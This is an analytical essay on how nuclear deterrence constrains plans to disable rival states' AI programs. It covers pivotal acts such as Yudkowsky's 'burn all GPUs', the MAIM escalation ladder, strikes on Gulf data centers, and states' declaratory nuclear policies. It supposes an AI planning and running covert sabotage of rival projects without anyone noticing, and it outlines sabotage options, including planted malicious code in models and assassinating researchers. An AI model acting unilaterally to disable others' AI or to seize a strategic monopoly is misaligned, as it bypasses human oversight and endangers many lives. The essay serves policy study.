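# Nuclear retaliation and plans to disable a state's AI program

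## Why nuclear weapons matter to plans for stopping AI programs

Some strategies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on one government or company stopping everyone else from building it. That actor could use sabotage, a cyberattack, missile strikes on data centers, or an operation that a very capable AI plans and runs itself. People who consider such strategies fear that a rival will either lose control of its AI or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would see either outcome as a threat to its survival. Nuclear weapons complicate these strategies because some of the rival AI projects are in countries that have them.

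An American laboratory working with its government might have the strongest AI in the world and conclude that every rival project has to stop, including one in China. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The laboratory's AI may be able to wreck the Chinese data centers, but China's leaders would still have their missiles and would have to decide what the attack meant and whether to respond. A Chinese laboratory that held the lead and wanted to stop the American projects would face the same problem, since the United States has about 3,700 warheads.

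### Pivotal acts

The most ambitious version of the plan is what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a single action that lastingly prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI and that usually takes a powerful AI to perform. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that whoever is ahead will have to perform one before others catch up. He expects the lead to be short because AI chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Two years after one actor gains the ability to destroy the world with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), he expects five more to have it. In his view, holding back would only delay the danger, and building a weak, harmless AI wouldn't stop the next laboratory from building a strong one.

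Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI builds microscopic machines that find and burn graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run most AI systems, across the world. He says he does not advocate this. He thinks it would be needlessly hard to build an AI that did it safely, and he calls the example "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" of what a real pivotal act would take. Someone who proposes a method for making AI safe can use the example to ask whether the method would work on a system strong enough to shut down every GPU on Earth, because a much weaker system would not stop a competitor from causing a catastrophe within months or a few years.

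He also denies that any gentler option exists. He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop opponents who are at roughly the same level and do not want to be stopped. The acting side also could not practice, since people would notice the failed attempts. Critics reject planning for pivotal acts altogether, partly because of how other states would react.

Yudkowsky does not discuss that reaction in the passage where he gives the GPU example. The rival he names there is Facebook AI Research, a company laboratory that could not retaliate militarily, and the difficulties he describes are engineering and keeping the AI under control. The omission is reasonable in an argument about how strong an AI has to be, but it makes the example a poor guide to what would happen if someone tried it, because many of the world's GPUs are in states that could respond with force.

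### How a weaker state deters a stronger one

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear reply. The threat is unlikely to work if the attacker can destroy the weapons before they are launched, so nuclear-armed states try to hide, move, bury or scatter at least part of their arsenals. A state that can absorb an attack and still deliver a devastating nuclear reply has a second-strike capability. To deter an attacker, the threatened reply must carry an expected loss large enough that the attacker prefers not to attack. Strategists call this unacceptable damage, and it can be less than the destruction of the attacker's whole country. The loss required depends on the attacker and on what it hopes to gain.

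An attacker can try to prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying the opponent's nuclear weapons first. Strategists call attacks on these weapons, as opposed to cities, counterforce. A counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate is a disarming first strike. Even a very successful strike could still leave enough warheads to retaliate. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of North Korea's estimated 60 warheads, three would remain. The same success rate against China would leave 31, and a rate of 99 percent would leave about six. Some of the surviving warheads would lack a working missile or an order to launch. Even so, few governments would knowingly accept the deaths from one or two explosions over large cities.

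A small nuclear arsenal can hold off a much stronger state. James Fearon, a political scientist, explains why in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war less because of their sheer power than because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces and economy, or on its allies. North Korea has a minuscule economy, 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's. In the pre-nuclear world, it would have been close to helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon judges that nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United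 States has not been able to make it give up its weapons program despite having thousands more warheads.

The comparison illustrates the logic but is weak evidence for it. Fearon notes that North Korea could do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles. North Korea also didn't test a nuclear device until 2006, more than half a century after the Korean War, and nobody had invaded in the meantime, so nuclear weapons can't be the only reason it hasn't been invaded. The example also concerns invasion and the overthrow of a government. That is an important limit for AI, because an attacker can burn a data center without taking territory or deposing anyone.

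For conflicts short of conquest, Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so each side's stakes matter at least as much as its conventional strength.

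The attacker's expected loss from nuclear retaliation is roughly *w* × *c* × *D*, where *w* is the chance that the attacked state's leaders decide to retaliate, *c* is the chance that they can carry out the decision, and *D* is the damage if they do. The attack looks worthwhile only if the expected gain is larger. If *w* is 10 percent and *c* is 90 percent, the attacker runs a 9 percent risk of losing cities. Nobody can measure these numbers in advance, and the formula leaves out conventional retaliation and the reactions of third countries.

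AI complicates deterrence by raising the perceived gain from an attack. Someone who believes that a rival's project will kill everyone may accept losses that would deter an ordinary government. Yudkowsky writes that he would settle for an AGI that performed its pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He is explaining how low he sets the bar for safe AI, not discussing war, but a decision-maker who shared that view would be very hard to deter. The attacked state may also believe that its survival is at stake, in which case both sides would be prepared to accept heavy losses.

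### Which nuclear-armed states build advanced AI

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their AI programs differ widely in size. The warhead figures in the table are Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 estimates. "Military stockpile" means warheads available for use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. The counts of AI models come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which charts notable models released in 2025 for selected countries. The shares of computing power come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates where AI chips have ended up since 2022.

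| State | Military stockpile | Total warheads | Advanced AI development and large computing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | No notable models in the chart |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Yes: 50 notable models; 72% of AI computing power |
| China | 620 | 620 | Yes: 30 notable models; about 10% of AI computing power |
| France | 290 | 370 | Small: 1 notable model; marginal in large computing clusters |
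| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Small: 1 notable model |
| India | 190 | 190 | No notable models in the chart |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | No notable models in the chart |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | No notable models in the chart |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | No notable models in the chart |

The figures in both halves of the table are less certain than they look. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same totals, but largely the same analysts produce both tallies, so the agreement is not an independent check. They consider the American figure well founded and several of the others highly uncertain. North Korea, for example, may have enough material for at least 90 warheads. China's stockpile is growing, and the US Department of Defense projected in 2022 that it would reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

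Even with generous allowance for error, the United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI computing power, and the United States is well ahead of China. In May 2025, Epoch AI put China's share of the performance of large GPU clusters at 15 percent and gave France only a marginal role. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. These figures depend on what the analysts count, and a country missing from a chart of selected countries may still have built some capacity.

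The most important cases are an American attack on China's AI program and a Chinese attack on the American one. Russia also matters because it has the largest usable nuclear stockpile. It has little AI worth attacking, but a plan to destroy every GPU would extend to Russian territory, and Russia would learn from an attack on China alone what the attacker could do.

### Three demands on the acting side

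Discussions of pivotal acts tend to conflate three requirements: disabling the AI projects, disabling them without provoking nuclear retaliation, and making retaliation impossible. A plan can meet one of these without meeting the others.

Disabling rival AI projects means targeting their chips, data centers and the people who know how to use them, and success depends on how long the rivals stay stopped. This is already hard, partly because the attacker has to know where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million high-end chips (in Nvidia H100 equivalents) into China by the end of 2025. But disabling the projects would leave nuclear forces intact. If every GPU in the world stopped working tomorrow, the nine nuclear-armed states would still have about 9,745 usable warheads. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age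 of AGI* that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment, and that long-range missiles can run on technology known in the 1950s.

Avoiding retaliation depends on the decisions of the attacked state's frightened leaders (*w* in the formula), which depend in turn on what they think has happened, whom they blame and what they expect next. There is some reason to think they might hold back. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not prevent the Russian invasion of Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A government that lost a data center to sabotage might likewise decide that the loss was not worth a nuclear war. But a pivotal act, by definition, does more than delay one project. It shuts the victim out of advanced AI for good while the attacker keeps its own, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states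 to treat a rival with vastly more powerful AI as a severe national security emergency. A more complete success would therefore give the victim more reason to see the act as a threat to its existence.

Making retaliation impossible means driving *c* to nearly zero, which requires a much greater level of power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly." Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its adversaries in most contests while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A strategic monopoly would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the monopolist's mercy. A state whose AI gave it only subnuclear dominance might be able to destroy every foreign data center while its own cities remained exposed to nuclear retaliation.

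According to Fearon, the owner could get beyond that only with a successful disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense against nuclear attack. He thinks both are unlikely, even with AI far beyond human ability. Goldstein and Salib are less sure and leave the question open. Fearon expects a cyberattack on a state's command systems to disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. The attacker would also have to do the same to every other nuclear-armed state that might join in.

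These last two demands, restraint and disarmament, interfere with each other, so disarmament is not a simple fallback in case restraint fails. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent. The belief does not have to be correct. Preparations that lower *c* can therefore raise *w*, and a government that hopes the victim will see its attack on data centers as limited has good reason to avoid being caught tracking the victim's submarines at the same time.

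## Ways to disable a state's AI program

How a government responds to an attack on its AI program depends partly on what the attacker does. Spies might copy a laboratory's files without anyone noticing for months, but everyone would know about a missile strike on a data center within the hour. Hendrycks and colleagues rank hostile acts from mildest to most severe in an escalation ladder, which is part of their theory of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In MAIM, rivals deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Someone who wanted to stop every rival project for good would have much the same options.

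The ladder has five rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical ("kinetic") attacks on data centers or their power plants, and broader hostilities. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds some harsher steps, including the assassination of leading AI researchers, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics over a wide area. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.) Delaney writes about a Chinese attack on American projects but notes that the same logic would apply if the roles were swapped.

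Neither list includes estimates of how many people each act would kill, and Delaney suggests a length of delay only for the high-altitude explosions. The table's death tolls and other delays are rough inferences from what each act would destroy.

| Act | What it hits | Possible delay | Deaths | Visibility and first hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Developers' messages, devices and facilities | None directly | None | Hidden; the victim probably sees nothing |
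| Covert sabotage | Training runs, data, chips | Weeks or months | Probably none | Hidden at first; looks like a bug or faulty hardware |
| Overt cyberattack | Data centers, power plants, code | Days to months; longer if equipment burns out | Few, unless power fails widely | Obvious; a sudden outage with an uncertain cause |
| Assassination | Leading researchers | Unknown | One or more per attack | Public; a murder with an unknown culprit |
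| Kinetic attack | A few data centers or power plants | Months to over a year | A few to hundreds | Unmistakable; explosions, and perhaps the start of a war |
| Broader hostilities | Many data centers, and targets unrelated to AI | One to several years | Hundreds to many thousands | Unmistakable; a war |
| Nuclear strikes | AI infrastructure and its surroundings | Years | Thousands to millions, depending on location | Unmistakable; a nuclear war |
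| High-altitude nuclear explosions | Electronics and the power grid across a continent | Years, according to Delaney | Few at once; possibly very many as services fail | Unmistakable; nuclear explosions and a vast blackout |

### Spying, sabotage and cyberattacks

An attacker can use espionage to learn how far an AI project has come and which sites matter, but this does not stop the project, so it is mostly preparation for a pivotal act. Spies can also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues class this theft with covert sabotage, one rung above espionage on their escalation ladder. It might help the attacker catch up, but the victim keeps its own copy. Spying can still cause alarm, because an investigator who finds an intruder in a data center's systems may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to copy files or to break something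 later.

In covert sabotage, insiders or hackers interfere with the data, software or chips so that a training run fails or produces a disappointing model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They point out that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so engineers may blame a bug. But the attacker may not know whether the sabotage worked. The developer can usually go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, losing the work done since then and the time spent finding the cause. Once it finds the cause, the same method is unlikely to work again. A government that expects sabotage might also blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

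Delaney describes a form of sabotage in which China plants hidden malicious code in American AI systems, or merely claims that it has. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own models with military work. A false claim would take China very little effort, but it would stop working once American engineers could rule it out.

A state that launches an overt cyberattack doesn't hide the attack, but may still deny responsibility. Establishing who carried it out could take much longer than an hour. How long the attack delays the AI program depends mostly on whether it damages equipment. A developer might restore deleted code from a backup in days, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that burnt-out power transformers can take years to replace.

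A cyberattack can also cause wider disruption than a missile strike, even though it is lower on the escalation ladder. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasts the local disruption from those strikes with earlier software failures at Amazon that caused outages around the world. Those failures were not attacks, but if a similar outage hit during a crisis, officials might be unable to tell for the first hour whether it was an accident.

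### Assassinations, strikes and nuclear weapons

Delaney ranks frequent assassinations as less severe than missile strikes. A single killing would probably achieve little, because many people at several companies know how to build advanced AI. Repeated killings would soon reveal a pattern. They would cause fewer deaths than a large missile attack, but a government might take the murder of its citizens more seriously than the loss of a building.

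Hendrycks and colleagues consider kinetic attacks on data centers "likely unnecessary" because they expect cyberattacks and sabotage to be enough. The highest rung of their escalation ladder still includes attacks on many data centers and threats against assets unrelated to AI. If an attacker did use missiles or bombs, the death toll would depend heavily on what they hit and where. A strike on a remote data center might kill only the people on shift, but destroying a power plant could cut power to hospitals and water pumps in places unconnected to AI.

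The nuclear options would do more damage without solving the attacker's main problems. A nuclear weapon that destroyed a data center would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, and the attacker would have started a nuclear war. High-altitude nuclear explosions would damage electronics through an electromagnetic pulse, and Delaney thinks a small number could set American AI development back by years. The estimate is uncertain because nobody has set off such a weapon over a modern continental power grid. The pulse might also disrupt military communications, so the victim could easily mistake it for the start of a larger nuclear attack.

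### Data centers hit in the Iran war

The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026 provides some evidence about physical strikes. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones hit two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

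Six months later, in September, AWS announced that it still could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of its three zones in the UAE, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A zone is a cluster of one or more data centers, and AWS keeps its zones apart so that the others can take over if one fails. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) describes two disruptions in Bahrain in March and a hit on another zone in April. The damage then exceeded what the backup arrangements could handle.

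Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers had moved to other regions before the losses became permanent, and that only data stored nowhere else was lost for good. A saved AI model could also survive an attack if a copy existed elsewhere.

An AI developer would find it harder than a bank to resume work after losing a data center. AWS operates in 39 regions, so an ordinary customer that loses service in one can rent what it needs in another. A developer that lost one of the world's largest AI data centers might not find enough available chips anywhere.

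The strikes also caused confusion, even though a war was under way and Iran was an obvious suspect. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* reported that same week that Amazon had not said whose drones hit the UAE sites. NDTV also said technical outages had closed the UAE stock market for two days, while AP described the disruption as limited.

The episode is useful evidence about damage and repair, but weak evidence about nuclear retaliation. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and the United States, where Amazon is based, was already at war with Iran. The sites were also general cloud facilities, and losing them did not threaten to shut any country out of advanced AI.

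### Whether data centers can be protected

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state cannot stop a determined rival from disabling its AI project. They say no current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. A state could build deep underground instead, but they expect construction to take three to five times as long and the total cost to reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the site and adding many more chips later would be difficult. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction or threaten something else the state values.

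The Gulf strikes support the claim about above-ground buildings. Iran did the damage with drones, which are much slower than hypersonic missiles. AP notes that data centers are hard to hide and that their guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders.

The UAE seems to think protection is worth attempting. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) draws on six unnamed people familiar with the plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The original design put everything on a single site of 10 square miles. Some of the sources say the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, with air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and some buildings underground. Officials are considering putting the facilities that hold the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company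 leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the new design was to approval or what it would cost, and nobody has tested whether the protection would work.

Even imperfect protection could matter, because an attacker would have to hit more targets and hit them harder. Delaney suggests that the United States might keep its AI program running through an attack by using hardened underground sites or distributed training, in which several data centers train one model together. He also gives the counterargument that AI computing is now highly centralized and that moving away from this would take a lot of time and money.

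A state can also rebuild. Suppose a country's AI computing power doubles every year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If chip deliveries and construction stayed on schedule, the country would add as much computing power in the next year as it had before the attack, and would return to its old level in about eleven months. After two years it would have 3.1 times its old level instead of four times, which would put it less than five months behind schedule. Construction would probably slow, since few investors want to pay for a building that someone may bomb, but a frightened government might pay instead.

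The government could also give the surviving chips to its most important project. If that project had 20 percent of the country's AI chips before an attack that destroyed half of the country's chips, and then received 90 percent of the remaining chips, it would have 45 percent of the original stock, more than twice what it had before the attack. Its researchers would also remember what they had learned, and better algorithms would let them do more with fewer chips.

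Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore probably right that a state cannot reliably protect a particular data center today. But an attacker may still be unable to keep a whole AI program disabled, especially if the state is willing to spend heavily and accept further losses.

### Why lasting denial looks like war

The delay an attacker needs depends on its purpose. Delaney counts an attack as a success for MAIM if it delays American AI development by at least six months, and that delay might give governments time to negotiate. A pivotal act, however, has to stop the rival permanently. An attacker relying on mild acts would have to keep repeating them, and each attempt would give the victim another chance to identify the attacker and fix the weakness it exploited.

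To make the delay last, the attacker would have to deal with everything that the victim could use to start again:

- **Chips:** The attacker would have to destroy the chips in use, find the hidden ones, and strike new data centers as the victim built them.
- **Factories:** Stopping the supply of new chips would probably mean attacking Taiwan, which is central to AI chip production. China would hurt itself by doing this, because its own developers use smuggled foreign chips. Attacks on factories would also work best early, before the victim had installed many chips, which is when the evidence that its AI was dangerous would be weakest.
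- **People:** Researchers who know how to build the systems could train new ones, so the attacker would have to kill, capture or otherwise stop many of them.
- **Copied weights:** A trained model is a set of files. The attacker could not easily confirm that it had found every copy.

An attacker that did all of this openly would bomb sites across a rival's territory, kill its scientists and perhaps attack a third country, possibly for years. Most governments would call that a war. The acts least likely to provoke retaliation delay a program the least, while those that might stop it for good are the hardest to present as limited. This trade-off applies to the methods on these lists, though an attacker could avoid it with an AI that could do all of this without anyone noticing.

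### How the victim could misread a limited attack

The victim might mistake even a small attack for something worse. One reason is entanglement, in which nuclear and non-nuclear functions share facilities or networks, so an attack on one threatens the other. AI computing adds to this problem because the companies that run large data centers also work for armed forces. NDTV notes that modern armies depend on computers for communications, intelligence and weapons targeting. Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure may seem more escalatory than the attacker intends, since that infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power.

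Attacking power supplies creates a similar risk. A power plant that serves a data center might also serve a radar station or part of the country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect attacks and carry launch orders. If the attacker disabled the plant and a warning system lost power, the victim's leaders might conclude that a disarming first strike was coming. Backup generators would help, but officers would still have to work out why the power had failed.

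A data center's location can also make it unclear what an attack is aimed at. The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, called Stargate UAE, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. Someone tracking a missile toward that area might not know whether it was aimed at the computers or the troops. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers in remote places to spare cities. Delaney adds that they should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, but only if the goal is to let rivals sabotage them, since a site that is safer to attack may also be more tempting.

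A defender may not be able to tell whether a missile in flight carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In a note on Chinese strikes against the United States, Delaney writes that China seemingly could not use its long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles in a way that would let the United States know the attack was non-nuclear. He thinks this might make China especially reluctant to try. American leaders would have roughly half an hour before the missiles landed to decide whether to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons before the incoming attack arrives. China's leaders could face a similar problem, since some American bombers can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons.

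The ambiguity gets worse as the attack gets larger. Hendrycks and colleagues want rival governments to agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that neither side misreads a limited act. Such an agreement might help after a single cyberattack. It would be much harder to rely on if dozens of long-range missiles were heading for data centers across the United States, because to American officers this would look very much like the start of a nuclear attack.

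## What nuclear-armed states say they would retaliate for

Most nuclear-armed states have made public statements about when they would use nuclear weapons, which strategists call declaratory policy. A government considering an attack on a rival's AI program can read these statements to learn which acts the rival has already linked to nuclear retaliation. Most of the statements name circumstances in which leaders keep the option of retaliating open, and few commit them to it. Several governments are deliberately vague so that an attacker cannot plan to stop just short of the limit.

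### The United States

In the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend the vital interests of the United States, its allies and its partners. These could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The administration gave a list of examples that it said was incomplete: attacks on civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command systems or the systems that warn of an incoming strike.

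People immediately disagreed about whether this was new. Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) quotes two officials who helped write the review, Robert Soofer and Greg Weaver, as saying that it did not differ from the Obama administration's policy. An analysis published by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, calls the added sentences unprecedented because they changed what counts as extreme. Air & Space Forces Magazine took them to cover a debilitating cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid. NTI's reading of the text is more convincing, because the Obama administration's 2010 review had left room for a nuclear response to conventional, chemical and biological attacks but had not extended this to infrastructure attacks of every kind. The officials may still have been right that no president's intentions had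 changed.

The Biden administration dropped the list. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) says the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, but that in a "narrow range of contingencies" they may still help deter other attacks with "strategic effect". The department considered two stricter policies, no first use (a promise to use nuclear weapons only after an opponent has done so) and sole purpose (under which the weapons would exist only to deter or answer a nuclear attack). It rejected both because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale. Biden had supported sole purpose as vice president, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy*.

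The second Trump administration is reviewing American nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that two senior officials previewed the results in August 2026 and confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same. The 2022 wording is the most recent from a full posture review, so it presumably still applies.

American policy also covers allies and partners, so it could apply to an attack on a data center or chip factory abroad. The United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none and comply with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. That promise would cover Japan if a laboratory there carried out a pivotal act, but it does not extend to China or Russia. In 2018, however, the United States reserved the right to adjust the promise as non-nuclear technologies for strategic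 attack spread, and an AI that could disable a country's industry would be an obvious reason to do so.

### Russia and North Korea

Russia's list is more specific. President Vladimir Putin approved the current policy on November 19, 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) gives five conditions that make nuclear use possible:

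- Russia has reliable data that someone has launched ballistic missiles at its territory or an ally's.
- An adversary uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad.
- An adversary acts against critical state or military infrastructure, and losing that infrastructure would disrupt a Russian nuclear response.
- An attack on Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
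- Russia has reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have taken off and are crossing its border.

The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that under the 2020 version, a conventional attack had to threaten "the very existence of the state" to justify a nuclear response. The doctrine now requires only a "critical threat", a term Russia has not defined.

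Russia's condition on ballistic missiles applies whatever the missiles carry, so one conventional missile aimed at a Russian data center could meet it. The condition on infrastructure covers "actions" of any kind, which would include a cyberattack. Russia also treats an attack by one member of an alliance as an attack by the whole alliance, so if a European member of NATO struck a Russian data center alone, Russia would hold the United States responsible as well under this policy.

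Russia only "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons in these cases, and the president decides whether to do so. One stated principle of Russia's policy is to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use.

North Korea comes closest to promising nuclear retaliation. Its law of September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command and control of its nuclear forces, though the law doesn't establish whether North Korea has a system that could do this. The law also permits nuclear use in response to an attack on the leadership or a devastating military attack on important strategic targets, or if North Korea judges either kind of attack to be imminent. North Korea's leaders might therefore see preparations for destroying every GPU in the world as the start of an attack on themselves.

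### China and India

China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) repeats the pledge and describes the arsenal as a means of deterring others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. If China's leaders kept the pledge, they would not answer any conventional attack or cyberattack on Chinese AI with nuclear weapons, however many people it killed.

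The pledge protects an attacker only if China's leaders know that the attack is not nuclear. China is improving its early warning and its ability to respond quickly. If its leaders mistook incoming conventional missiles for nuclear ones and launched nuclear weapons in response, they would see the launch as retaliation that the pledge allows. Some Chinese military writers have discussed exceptions to the pledge, such as a conventional attack that threatens China's nuclear forces, but the government has never adopted one.

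Outsiders also doubt China's no-first-use pledge because its arsenal is growing. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports the pledge alongside an American intelligence claim that China has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. The buildup is weak evidence of a change in policy, because a state that expects to absorb a first strike has good reason to build more missiles. But a larger force would also give China's leaders options they did not have when they first made the pledge.

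India has a similar policy, set out in a doctrine it published in January 2003. It would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, but it keeps the option of a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. In 2019, its defense minister, Rajnath Singh, said that the future of the policy would depend on circumstances.

### France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Israel

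France would use nuclear weapons to defend its "vital interests", which it deliberately does not define exactly. The president alone decides, according to Novinite's *Macron Declares Europe's Nuclear Dawn*. President Emmanuel Macron updated the policy in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on March 2, 2026. According to the Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée*, he left many parts of French doctrine unchanged but introduced *dissuasion avancée* (roughly, "forward deterrence"), which the institute sees as a complement to NATO's nuclear deterrence. Fayet (2026), writing for the French research institute Ifri, notes that Macron called a rigid guarantee to allies unwise and refused to share the final decision, its planning or its execution. A government considering an attack on a data center in Germany therefore could not tell from the speech whether France would treat that as an attack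 on French vital interests.

The United Kingdom would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defense, including the defense of its NATO allies, and is deliberately ambiguous about when, how and on what scale it would use them. Like the United States, it promises not to use them against non-nuclear states that comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2021, it reserved the right to review that promise if emerging technologies could do as much harm as weapons of mass destruction. It did not mention AI specifically, but advanced AI might qualify.

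Pakistan rejects a no-first-use policy and has never published a full doctrine. In the early 2000s, Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran the military body in charge of the arsenal, gave the best-known account of Pakistan's thresholds for nuclear use. He told two Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilized it from within.

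Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. It says only that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East, so it has no stated conditions for nuclear retaliation.

### Three attacks on an AI program

Three hypothetical attacks show how these policies might apply. In the first, hackers ruin a training run but harm nobody and damage nothing else. In the second, conventional missiles destroy a data center and kill civilians. The third is a similar missile attack that also disables the victim's early-warning or nuclear command networks.

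In the table, "inside" means the attack meets a published condition for possible nuclear use, and "gap" means the government has deliberately left the answer open. The classifications are interpretations of the wording and assume that the victim correctly understands what happened. The cases are mostly hypothetical for states with little AI.

| State | Ruined training run | Missiles on a data center | Missiles plus blinded networks |
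|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably outside | Gap | Gap; inside under the 2018 wording |
| Russia | Outside | Inside if the missiles are ballistic or the launch is massive; otherwise gap | Inside if it would disrupt a nuclear response |
| China | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| France | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| United Kingdom | Probably outside | Gap | Gap |
| India | Outside | Outside | Outside |
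| Pakistan | Probably outside | Gap | Gap |
| North Korea | Probably outside | Gap | Inside; automatic strike if nuclear command is in danger |
| Israel | No stated policy | No stated policy | No stated policy |

Of the three cases, the ruined training run carries the least risk of nuclear retaliation. The United States claims to set a very high bar for nuclear use, and losing a few months' work would not normally come close to it. The American wording leaves some room for retaliation because it depends on an attack's effects, not on how many people die. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Strategy and Policy*, a fact sheet on the 2022 review, refers to "high consequence" attacks by non-nuclear means. If American leaders believed that a training run would decide whether the country stayed secure, they could argue that sabotaging it had strategic effect. That argument would be strained after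 one failed run, but stronger if sabotage had permanently shut the country out of advanced AI.

Civilian deaths play a fairly small part in the wording of these conditions. The United States mentioned attacks on civilians in 2018, but Russia's conditions depend on the type and number of incoming weapons and what they threaten. A ballistic missile that hit an empty building would meet one of Russia's conditions, while a single cruise missile that killed 200 people might not meet any. Deaths would probably matter far more to the leaders deciding whether to retaliate, because they would face a frightened and angry public.

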